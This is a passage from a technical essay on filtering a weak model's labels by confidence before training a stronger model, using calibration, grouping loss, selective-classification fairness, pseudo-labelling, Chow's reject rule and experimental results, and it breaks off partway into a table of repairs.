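Statisticians call the loss from such hidden differences *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate it and found it in modern image and language networks, notably when the data differed from the training data. It also occurs in chat models. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the small model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and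 measured its confidence by the consistency of repeated answers. The overall calibration curve was close to the ideal diagonal, but calibration was better for well-known people than for obscure ones, and it was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss was still only 0.002, smaller than the calibration loss of 0.013. This estimate doesn't replace separate curves for each group, because it is only a lower bound and because an average over everyone can be small even if a few groups fare very badly.

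The pattern can also appear when the judge is perfectly rational. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, simulated an ideal judge who decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. The judge knows how common each level of difficulty is, but not how difficult the current trial is. The judge was perfectly calibrated over all trials, but overconfident on hard ones and underconfident on easy ones, because sorting trials by difficulty uses information the judge didn't have.

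Their simulation is also a worse case for filtering than the worked example. Within each level of difficulty, the judge's accuracy was the same at every level of confidence, so a threshold would have dropped hard trials without raising accuracy among the remaining trials at any given level. Experiments with animals are more encouraging. In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) analysed a similar task in which two monkeys could sometimes take a small, certain reward instead of betting on their answer. When the monkeys turned down the certain reward, they were right more often than on trials of similar difficulty without that option, so their confidence carried some information beyond difficulty. The paper's model of a judge with incomplete knowledge of the task also reproduced the hard-easy effect.

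A good result on the calibration check also depends on the mix of items. Suppose the judge stays the same, but the next batch contains 6,000 hard items and 4,000 easy ones. Labels at 90.5% confidence are now right only 82.7% of the time, and the error rate among the labels that pass rises from 4.3% to 10.1%. Real shifts in the data can do more harm because they can also make the evidence itself less reliable. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reports experiments with corrupted photographs in which more severe corruption left filtered accuracy further below what a perfect ranking of the same answers would achieve.

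### Separating lost coverage from overconfidence

The original judge loses most of the hard items and is overconfident about the rest. To test whether poor calibration causes both problems, we can give the judge the right value of d for each item, so that it is perfectly calibrated in both groups and β is 1.

With the threshold still at 90.5%, the filter now keeps easy labels with |x| as low as 0.9, but hard labels only if |x| reaches 4.5. It keeps about 4,570 easy labels, 110 of them wrong, and essentially no hard labels, since only about one hard item in 85,000 has evidence that strong.

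So correcting the hard-easy effect removes the hard items altogether, because the evidence on them almost never justifies 90% confidence. The original judge's overconfidence let 437 hard items through the filter, which introduced 120 confident errors. Its underconfidence on easy items kept out about 1,740 easy labels, of which 95% were right.

The two judges keep different numbers of labels at the same threshold, so comparing them is fairer when each keeps 3,267. The informed judge keeps that many at a threshold of 96.7%. The table also includes a random selection of the same size.

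| How the team picks 3,267 labels | Easy (wrong) | Hard (wrong) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,287 (242) | 980 (393) | 19.4% |
| By the original judge's confidence | 2,830 (21) | 437 (120) | 4.3% |
| By the informed judge's confidence | 3,267 (33) | 0 | 1.0% |

The more accurately confidence reflects the chance of being right, the fewer errors and hard items the filter keeps. A team that evaluated its filter only by the error rate would prefer the informed judge and end up with a training set with no hard questions.

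Better calibration wouldn't make those 437 hard labels any more accurate either. Within the hard group, both judges are more confident when |x| is larger, so they rank the labels in the same order, and the top 437 contain about 120 errors whichever judge picks them. If the team lowered the threshold to 67.9%, the informed judge would let through the same 437, but also about 6,230 easy labels. The team would then know how doubtful the hard labels were, whereas the original judge puts them at 90% or more.

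The near-total loss of hard items depends on how hard they are. If d were 1 instead of 0.5, the judge would get 69% of them right. At the 90.5% threshold, the informed judge would then keep about 129 hard labels, 9 of them wrong, while the original judge would keep about 544, 68 of them wrong. The informed judge would still keep fewer wrong labels but also fewer labels overall, though the loss would be less severe than at d = 0.5.

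### Why one adjustment for all items can't help

The usual response to overconfidence is recalibration. The team checks some labels, finds that answers at 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, and replaces every 95% with 85%. It adjusts other levels the same way, always giving a higher original value a higher adjusted value.

Such a curve can't change which labels a fixed-percentage filter keeps. If label A's confidence was higher than label B's before the adjustment, it still is afterwards. The most confident 30% of labels are therefore the same as before, with the same errors and share of hard items. Rabanser and Papernot make this argument for recalibration in general.

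Recalibration does change how many labels pass if the threshold stays at a fixed number. Suppose the judge in the example exaggerated and stated 1/(1 + exp(−3|x|)) instead. A 90.5% threshold would then admit 6,401 labels, 635 of them wrong. Halving the judge's log-odds would improve the filter by bringing it back to the original 3,267 labels and 141 errors. But the team could get the same labels by raising the threshold to 98.9% and leaving the confidence values alone. Recalibration can only move the filter to another existing row of the threshold table.

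In the original example, perfect overall recalibration would change almost nothing, lowering the required |x| from 1.5 to 1.46 and letting in about 145 more labels. The judge's log-odds should be multiplied by 5/3 on easy items but by 1/3 on hard ones, so each group needs a different correction. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) similarly proves that no single multiplier can calibrate confidence for the whole of a population that mixes ordinary and outlying data.

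Rounding is one exception to the rule about order. If the adjustment gives the same confidence value to labels whose values used to differ, any choice between them is arbitrary. This is why Rabanser and Papernot advise against *histogram binning*, which replaces all confidence values in a band with one number. Language models that state confidence in multiples of five also produce ties, even before any recalibration.

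*Temperature scaling*, the most common method for neural networks, can change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two possible answers. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. For example, a model might give 60% to one of eight options and 40% to another on one question, and 65% to one option and 5% to each of the other seven on a second question. With T = 2, the top probability falls from 60% to 55% on the first question and from 65% to 34% on the second, so the first now ranks higher. Such reversals seem to matter little in practice. Rabanser and Papernot cite studies that found small improvements from temperature scaling, while *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the effect on filtering as negligible.

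In experiments with image classifiers of three sizes, temperature scaling improved calibration in each case but left the quality of the filter largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the filter most, because it changed which images the system was most confident about.

Rabanser and Papernot also offer a way to divide up a filter's shortfall. A perfect ranking would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one, so in the worked example it could keep 3,267 labels without any errors. The original judge's labels are 4.3 points short of that. The informed judge, which ranks items as well as the evidence allows, is 1.0 point short. The other 3.3 points come from ranking items in the wrong order. An increasing adjustment recovers none of them, because that requires information that distinguishes hard from easy items.

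### Filters that widen the gap between groups

In the worked example, filtering at first widens the accuracy gap between easy and hard labels only slightly, from about 30 points with no filter to 31 at a threshold of 67.9%, then narrows it as the threshold rises further. But in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed that with real models, a stricter threshold can improve accuracy overall while reducing it in the group where the model is weakest.

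They explain this using the *margin* of each answer, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence as half the log-odds, so a pure guess between two answers has a margin of zero. A filter with threshold τ keeps right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less. If F(τ) is the share of a group's margins below τ, the accuracy of the labels that pass is

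A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

Whether this rises with τ depends on the shape of F. Jones and colleagues prove a rule for symmetric distributions that are *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean. Bell curves meet this condition. If the group's accuracy is at least 50% without a filter, a stricter threshold never lowers it, and if it is below 50%, a stricter threshold never raises it.

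In the worked example, the judge is right on 60% of the hard items. Because that is more than half, filtering at the 90.5% threshold raises accuracy, but only to 72.5%. If the evidence on those items instead tended to mislead, with a mean of −0.25, the judge would be right on 40% of them before filtering and only 27% after. The filter would still keep 437 hard labels, but 317 of them would be wrong. Filtering would have this effect on questions that mislead nearly everyone.

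A weaker group can also improve with filtering and still get less than its share of the benefit. As a benchmark, Jones and colleagues use a hypothetical filter that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real one but draws them from each group without favouring either. In the worked example at the 90.5% threshold, the benchmark would keep about 784 hard labels, 89% of them right, while the original judge keeps 437, 72.5% of them right. They prove that a weaker group never does better than this benchmark if its margins follow the same log-concave curve as everyone else's, shifted towards zero. The original judge's margins meet this condition exactly because it applies the same formula to both groups.

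More generally, for two groups that both start above 50% correct, the weaker one can match the benchmark at every threshold only if

f_strong(0) / f_weak(0) ≤ error rate of strong group / error rate of weak group,

where f(0) is the density of margins at zero, which shows how quickly a group loses labels as the threshold starts to rise. For the original judge, the left side is 0.47 and the right side is 0.26, so the condition fails. The informed judge meets it, with 0.09 on the left, because its margins on hard items bunch tightly around zero. But meeting the condition isn't enough. With a threshold of 60%, the informed judge's hard labels are 67% right and the benchmark's are 72%. Falling short of this benchmark is therefore no proof of miscalibration.

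Jones and colleagues tested ordinary image and text classifiers on five datasets that make it easy for a model to learn a misleading shortcut. In one dataset of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women, so a model can partly rely on sex to judge hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

| Dataset | Task | Group where the model was typically weakest | Effect of a stricter threshold on that group's accuracy |
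|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Blond men | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Waterbirds on land backgrounds | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Does the X-ray show fluid around the lung? | Patients with fluid but no support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Toxic comments that mention a Christian identity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | "Neither" pairs with negation words | Rose slowly |

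Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy in the weakest group from 65% to 75%, but it raised accuracy in the next weakest group from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, the model was right less than half the time about blond men, and filtering lowered that accuracy further, as the theorem predicts. The theorem doesn't cover the irregular results for Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the weakest group started above 50% but its margins had a long tail of confident errors. The results were similar when the researchers measured confidence by randomly switching off parts of the network and seeing how much the predictions varied.

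The X-ray example shows why this matters when mistakes do serious harm. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain. It then does worst on patients with fluid but no drain, who may be the ones not yet diagnosed or treated.

When the researchers trained models to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst, the groups had similar accuracy before any threshold was applied. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in the weakest group on every dataset, at a rate close to the benchmark. This training requires a group label for each example.

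### Calibration within groups protects accuracy, not coverage

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proved that if a two-choice classifier's scores are calibrated separately for every group, a stricter threshold never reduces accuracy in any of them. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the idea to models that predict a quantity, and gives a condition under which filtering reduces the average squared error in every subgroup.

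This guarantee doesn't extend to the groups in Jones and colleagues' work, which are defined by an attribute together with the right answer, because Bu and colleagues define groups by an attribute alone, such as sex. Suppose a model says "not blond" with 98% confidence for each of 1,000 photographs of men, and 20 of the men are blond. The model is perfectly calibrated for men, and a 90% threshold keeps every label, but all 20 labels for blond men are wrong. Checking calibration by sex wouldn't reveal this. A team without an answer key can't form such a group in advance, so it can't set a separate threshold for it. It can look for the problem only in labels it has checked by hand.

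The guarantee also doesn't constrain how many labels each group keeps. The informed judge satisfies it perfectly but loses virtually all the hard items. Jones and colleagues focused on accuracy and left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work, and several recent papers have examined it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that withholding uncertain predictions can amplify disparities when the uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about small subgroups, and adds that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, which can hide differences within them.

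*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. It leaves their predictions unchanged and measures which inputs pass when one threshold applies to every group, reporting coverage and error rates. A team assessing a filter needs both numbers for each difficulty group. In the worked example, the original judge keeps 40% of easy items with an error rate of 0.7%, and 15% of hard items with an error rate of 27%. The informed judge keeps 65% of easy items with an error rate of 2.4%, and no hard items.

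## What filtered labels do to the model trained on them

A student model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, so the number of errors that pass a filter doesn't show how much harm they do. The student may give the right answer to a mislabeled item because similar items are labeled correctly. It may also answer hard questions well even though the filter removed most of them from its training data. Both depend on where the wrong labels and missing questions fall in the data. The oldest evidence comes from models that label their own training data.

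### Training on a model's own confident labels

Confidence filters were common in image recognition before people applied them to the labels of language models. In *pseudo-labelling*, a model trains on its own predictions for unlabelled data as if they were correct. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined this with a fixed threshold. Each training step uses a batch of labelled images and seven times as many unlabelled ones, which go through the following procedure:

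1. The model sees a slightly altered copy of the image, flipped or shifted, and gives a probability for each class.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's label. Otherwise the image plays no part in this step.
3. The model sees a heavily distorted copy of the same image and trains to give that label.

The whole loss is

loss = ℓ + λ × (1/n) Σ [max qᵢ ≥ τ] × H(q̂ᵢ, pᵢ),

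where ℓ is the ordinary loss on the labelled images and λ is a weight. For unlabelled image *i*, qᵢ holds the probabilities for the slightly altered copy, q̂ᵢ is the most probable class and pᵢ is the prediction for the distorted copy. H is a penalty that shrinks as pᵢ gives more probability to q̂ᵢ. The square bracket equals 1 if the image passes the threshold τ and 0 if it doesn't. Because *n* counts rejected images too, the unlabelled data has little influence early in training, when few images pass.

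With 250 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the method had a test error of 5.1%, compared with 41.9% for training on the labelled photographs alone. The researchers then varied the threshold on one selection of 250 labels.

| Threshold | Images kept at the end of training | Wrong labels among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
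| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.90 | 99.2% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.97 | 96.4% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of the labels matters more than their quantity. The results at lower thresholds support this, but from 0.75 upwards the test errors differ by less than they typically vary between selections of 250 labels. Even a threshold of 0.99 kept 92% of the images, so the experiment provides little evidence about a filter that keeps a third of the labels, as in the worked example.

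Here the model being trained also chooses which images to use, and it reassesses every image as training goes on. An image it rejects early can pass once the model has improved. A team that filters a weak model's labels once, before training, never reconsiders the hard items it rejected.

A fixed threshold still neglects classes that the model finds hard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, let the threshold vary by class. They count how many unlabelled images the model currently assigns to each class with at least 95% confidence, and divide by the count for the leading class to get a ratio r. The threshold for the class is then

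0.95 × r / (2 − r).

A class with half as many confident predictions as the class with the most gets a threshold of about 0.32. This deliberately admits more doubtful labels from hard classes, whereas calibrating confidence within each group would exclude more of them. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the rule reduced the error from 46.4% to 39.9% with four labels per class. But on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 3.8% to 8.2% with 40 labels. This may be because the rule assumes that classes are about equally common, and the digits in SVHN are not. A rare class produces few confident predictions even if it is easy.

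With all such methods, a model can fit its own early mistakes, grow more confident in them and become harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this *confirmation bias*. They trained a network on 4,000 correct labels from CIFAR-10 and all its own predictions, without a threshold, and got an error of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, cut the error to 7.2%. With only 500 correct labels, the error was 32.1% even with blending. A batch of 100 images contained about one of these labels, too few to counteract the wrong predictions, so Arazo and colleagues also guaranteed a minimum number of correct labels in every batch.

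### Majority votes that reinforce mistakes

Language models can train on their own answers in a similar way. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model writes many answers to a problem that has no answer key. The method chooses the label by agreement instead of confidence, using the most common answer. Training then rewards every answer that matches the label.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. When it is wrong, training rewards it and gives correct answers no reward, so the wrong answer becomes more common and is more likely to win the next vote.

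A wrong answer that wins the vote can quickly become dominant. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to a problem are the same wrong answer, 30% are right, and the rest are scattered. If the model writes 16 answers, the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one about 68% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If the reward then doubles the odds of the wrong answer, its share rises to 57% and the right answer's share falls to 21%. The wrong answer now wins about 96% of the time. Writing more answers at the start makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With 64 answers, it wins the first vote about 83% of the time.

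*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems far too hard for it. Nearly all the majority labels were wrong from the start. As training continued, the share of answers that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. A filter on agreement would have kept more and more of the labels as the model got worse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating wrong majority labels as a fixed feature of the problems and overlooking how the labels deteriorate during training.

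In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the weak model produces its labels before the student starts training, so this loop can't form. It could if each student became the next teacher, but when Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried that on chess puzzles, the gains accumulated. Their largest student solved 48.2% of the test puzzles at the end of a chain of filtered models, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Their filter had learned from correctly labelled puzzles to recognise right answers, so it gave the chain an outside check that a majority vote lacks.

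### Why systematic errors do more harm than random ones

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can have very different effects on a student model. In the earlier example based on Qu and colleagues' formula, where one answer has a 95% probability of being better, flipping a random fifth of the labels lowered the student's target log-odds from 2.9 to 1.2. The student becomes less confident but still assigns the better answer a higher probability in every case.

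Now suppose the same number of flipped labels all fall on one recognisable quarter of the items, where they make up 80% of the labels. The target stays at 2.9 on the other three quarters. On the quarter with the flipped labels, the probability that the label favours the better answer is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, so the target is −1.2. The student therefore learns to prefer the worse answer there, and more data would make it learn this more reliably.

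A weak model's errors are of the second kind. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object to treating them as noise, because the labels aren't corrupted at random. A given teacher gets certain items wrong and would get them wrong again. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, for models that predict a quantity, training on biased weak labels doesn't yield a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the truth as the data grows. Mixing in data from another source generally doesn't help if that source is also biased.

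A confidence filter makes errors rarer but also more systematic. In the worked example, the 90.5% threshold raised the hard items' share of the errors from 62% to 85%. Whether a student model learns those errors depends on which items it can distinguish. If it can only separate hard items from easy ones, 72.5% of the hard labels it trains on are still right, so training should favour the correct answer. But in the variant where the evidence on hard items tended to mislead, 73% of the hard labels that passed the filter were wrong, so training would consistently favour the wrong answer on those items.

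### How a student can overrule its labels

A strong student sometimes does better than its teacher on the items the teacher labelled, and also does well on items the teacher left unlabelled. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan call these effects *pseudolabel correction* and *coverage expansion*. They explain them using neighbours, which are items with nearly the same meaning, such as paraphrases of one sentence.

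Call the rightly labelled items of a class A and the wrongly labelled ones B. The condition, which they call *expansion*, is that for every large enough set U of items in B,

share of A that neighbours U > c × share of B that lies in U,

for some constant c. In plain words, wrongly labelled items have plenty of rightly labelled neighbours.

Suppose 900 positive film reviews are labelled correctly (A), 100 are labelled incorrectly (B), and c is 0.5. If a student copies the wrong label on 40% of B, the neighbours of those 40 reviews include more than 20% of A, or 180 reviews. If the student gives neighbours the same answer, it gets those reviews wrong too. It also disagrees with the 60 wrong labels it didn't copy, so it disagrees with more than 240 training labels in total. A student that gets all 1,000 reviews right disagrees with only 100, so training that minimises disagreement favours the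 correct student. The proofs need only a weaker assumption, that the student gives most items the same answer as most of their neighbours.

The effect of filtered labels depends on the student model as well as the data. A teacher might label a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and leave the rest unlabeled. A student that only counts words can reproduce those labels perfectly by using the same two words, but then it repeats the teacher's mistakes and can only guess on reviews that contain neither word. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of what sentences mean can correct some of those mistakes and also classify the unlabeled reviews.

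The same reasoning applies to items that a confidence filter drops. If the filter removes scattered hard questions but leaves similar ones with right labels, the loss may barely affect the student. If it removes nearly everything on an obscure topic, the student has almost no similar questions to learn from. The theory also assumes that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong. Its results also hold for divisions finer than classes, but a group of misleading questions with mostly wrong labels would violate that assumption.

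*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) offers a different mechanism, which depends on items that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. Suppose some negative reviews contain the word "horrible" and are also sarcastic. A weak model labels them correctly because of the word. A strong model trained on those labels can learn that sarcasm also signals a bad review, and then recognise sarcastic reviews that contain no obvious word. The paper supports this with theory and experiments, but it considers only two levels of difficulty.

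If this mechanism is right, a filter can drop every purely hard item and still keep the overlapping items, which the student needs to learn the hard pattern. The overlapping items should pass easily because the weak model is confident about the easy pattern. But the weak model can't distinguish them from items that have only the easy pattern, so a strict threshold could leave many confident labels but few items that teach the student anything hard.

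### What happened when researchers filtered weak labels

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked a weak model each question several times, reordering the answer options or changing the wording. They kept the half of the questions with the most consistent answers, measured by lowest entropy. They also tried keeping every question but giving more weight to answers the model repeated more often. The table shows the students' average accuracy over four pairs of models, with training sets of equal size for each method.

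| Test | No filter | Most consistent half | All questions, weighted | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 82.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 88.5% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 49.7% | 50.5% | 52.6% | 58.0% |
| ETHICS (moral common sense) | 67.0% | 81.6% | 74.1% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 11.3% |

Filtering beat no filtering in 14 of the 16 comparisons at equal size, tied in one and lost in one. The only large gain was on ETHICS, where unfiltered training had left every student well below its teacher. On MMLU, weighting the labels helped more than discarding half the questions, perhaps because models trained on fewer questions do worse on a broad test of knowledge. Unlike the unfiltered sets, the filtered and weighted sets also contained reworded questions, so some of the improvement may come from more varied wording.

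Filtering could not have helped much on GSM8K. The weak models solved 6% to 12% of the test problems, so even their more consistent answers must often have been wrong.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared several filters with a random selection of the same number of weak labels, which separates the benefit of choosing labels from the harm of having fewer. Their own filter is the small network that takes the weak model's activations as input. The table again shows the students' average accuracy.

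| How the labels were chosen | Knowledge questions (8 students) | Competition maths (4 teacher-student pairs) | Chess puzzles (8 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 71.8% | 24.9% | 30.2% |
| By answer probability | 71.9% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| By stated confidence | not reported | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| By the trained network | 74.2% | 26.0% | 34.8% |
| Correct labels instead | 74.3% | 26.9% | 37.0% |

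Filtering by the weak model's answer probability was barely better than picking at random, except in chess. Filtering by stated confidence was slightly worse than random on both tasks where the researchers tried it. The trained network recovered nearly all the benefit of correct labels on knowledge questions. Even a small change to the confidence signal helped there, as students reached 73.4% when the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt before computing answer probabilities. So a confidence filter may disappoint more because its signal separates correct labels from incorrect ones poorly than because of any general limit on filtering.

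The students in the maths experiments were Qwen models, which can improve at maths even when the rewards carry little information about correctness, so the researchers repeated the test with a Llama student and a weaker Gemma teacher, keeping 500 of about 7,500 problems. Without further training, the student got 45.8% right. Training on randomly chosen weak labels reduced this to 43.0%. Filtering by confidence, which kept the labels with the highest answer probabilities, did worse than random selection and reduced it to 41.3%. Training on the labels selected by the trained network raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels.

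Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep every training item. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it already knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, they replace the weak label with the strong model's own answer. Otherwise, they keep the weak label and adjust it slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With a weak model of 1.8 billion parameters and a strong one of 14 billion, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.6% on school science, from 80.9% to 83.4% on true-or-false trivia, and from 81.4% to 83.9% on reading comprehension.

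But this signal was less reliable on harder tasks. When trained on one set of science questions, the estimate had an AUROC of 0.89 on another science set and about 0.80 on the trivia and reading comprehension questions. On GSM8K, which the strong model found much harder, its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance, so a team relying on it there would replace weak labels with the strong model's answers more or less at random. Training the estimate on GSM8K itself raised the AUROC only to 0.69. Lang, Huang and Li say their estimate generalises across difficulties, which seems overstated given the GSM8K result.

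Another way to keep the doubtful questions is to return to them later. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) first trains the strong model on the weak labels that pass a consistency filter. The improved model then labels the discarded questions, and a second filter removes the answers it is uncertain about. This second stage is meant to address the problem that filtering can lower the quality of the questions while raising the quality of the labels.

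None of these experiments trains a student on one filtered mixture and reports its accuracy separately for easy and hard test items. The closest is a comparison by Uzunoğlu and colleagues on the Easy and Challenge versions of ARC, a set of school science questions. Compared with random selection, the trained network's selection raised average accuracy by 2.7 points on Easy and 0.9 on Challenge. Training on correct labels raised it by 2.8 and 0.9 points, so the filter captured almost all the available gain on both. But each student was trained and tested on the same version, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a filter removes the hard questions from a mixture.

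### Whether losing the hard items matters

Researchers disagree about how much a model needs hard examples. Peter Hase and colleagues titled a 2024 paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, while a 2025 paper is titled *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels: It's Not So Easy*. Anyone comparing results has to check what "hard" means in each study, because difficulty for people and difficulty for models agreed only loosely in Bao and colleagues' maths problems.

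The competition maths experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues supports the optimistic side. Their filter chose 416 of 2,749 problems from Omni-MATH, a set with difficulty ratings. The table shows the labels it kept from the weakest teacher. A label counts as right if either an automatic parser or an AI judge accepted it.

| Difficulty rating | Problems available | Labels kept | Right among those kept |
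|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 (71%) | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 (31%) | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 (9%) | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 (4%) | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 (2%) | 21% |

Both drawbacks from the worked example appear here in real data. Problems rated 4 or above made up two thirds of those available but only 12% of the labels kept. About four in five of the labels kept for these problems were wrong, and they accounted for nearly a third of the errors that passed the filter.

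Yet training on this mostly easy selection improved the student models' scores on AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, almost as much as training on the same number of correct labels. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% for correct labels, and the 8-billion-parameter model went from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4%. So a training set can lose nearly all its hard problems and still improve results on a hard test. These were Qwen models, though, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with the labels.

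Experiments with images support the same conclusion when correct labels are very scarce. Sohn and colleagues gave their method one labelled photograph for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. With the most typical photographs, the model reached a median accuracy of 78%. With the least typical, it reached 10%, no better than guessing. But the model could also use all the other photographs without their labels, so it could learn from typical images first and then from unusual ones. A student that trains only on labels that pass a filter can't do this, because it doesn't train on the remaining examples.

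The chess experiments come closest to isolating the effect of losing hard items. The trained network tended to select easier puzzles, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a control set with the same mix of difficulty ratings but without choosing labels for correctness. The control set had about the same share of wrong labels as a random selection. The table gives the share of test puzzles that students of four sizes solved.

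| Training puzzles | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Easier mixture, labels not filtered | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Trained network's selection | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |

An easier mixture raised the scores of the two smaller students by 2.7 points each but lowered those of the larger ones by 1.0 and 2.2 points. Choosing accurate labels at the same difficulty raised the largest student's score by 8.2 points, so the filter was still clearly worthwhile, but part of that gain only offset the harm from removing hard puzzles. This harm appeared only in the stronger students, which are the ones that weak-to-strong training is meant for.

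The confident errors, by contrast, did no visible harm in chess. About 4.7% of the labels that passed the filter were wrong according to the answer key, but replacing them with the official moves made all four students slightly worse. A chess program rated many of these moves at least as good as the official ones, so the true error rate was lower than 4.7%. In maths or medicine, an answer marked wrong is seldom as good as the official one.

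## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Dropping hard items and training on wrong labels for them both do harm, and most ways of reducing one increase the other. To choose between repairs, a team has to decide how much worse one is than the other.

### Chow's rule

Engineers working on pattern recognition faced the same choice when a machine couldn't read a character with certainty. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting such cases. Let p be the probability that a label is right, W the cost of training on a wrong label, and D the cost of dropping a label. The team should keep the label when

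(1 − p) × W < D, which is the same as p > 1 − D/W.

If a wrong label does 10.5 times as much harm as a dropped one, the threshold is 90.5%, as in the worked example. The threshold depends only on this ratio. With two possible answers, p is never below 50%, so a team should keep every label if dropping one does more than half as much harm as keeping a wrong one.

Some teams can't put a number on how much worse a wrong label is than a rejected one. They might instead set a maximum error rate and keep as many labels as it allows, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. A team that sets an error limit has therefore also chosen, perhaps without noticing, how heavily to weigh a wrong label against a rejected one.

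When hard items are also high-stakes, the threshold can move either way. Suppose a wrong label on a hard item does 50 units of harm and dropping the item still does 1. The threshold rises to 98%. But if dropping the high-stakes item does 20 units of harm, the threshold falls to 60%. The team therefore has to ask what the student would do without the label. If the student would refuse a doubtful request anyway, dropping the label does little harm.

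The rule also needs p to be right for each item it is applied to. In the worked example, hard labels with a stated confidence of 90.5% are right only 67.9% of the time. Keeping one costs 0.321 × 10.5, or about 3.4 on average, while dropping it costs 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere, though, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

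The original judge's mistake does no harm if a team considers losing a hard item 3.4 times as bad as losing an easy one, because the judge then lets through exactly the hard labels the team should want.

### The repairs on the same data

The worked example has 7,000 easy and 3,000 hard questions, and the filter keeps 2,830 easy labels, 21 of them wrong. The table shows how several repairs would affect the hard labels and the whole training set, assuming the expert is always right.

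| Repair | Hard labels kept (wrong) | Hard share of training weight | Error rate by weight | Labels the expert checks |
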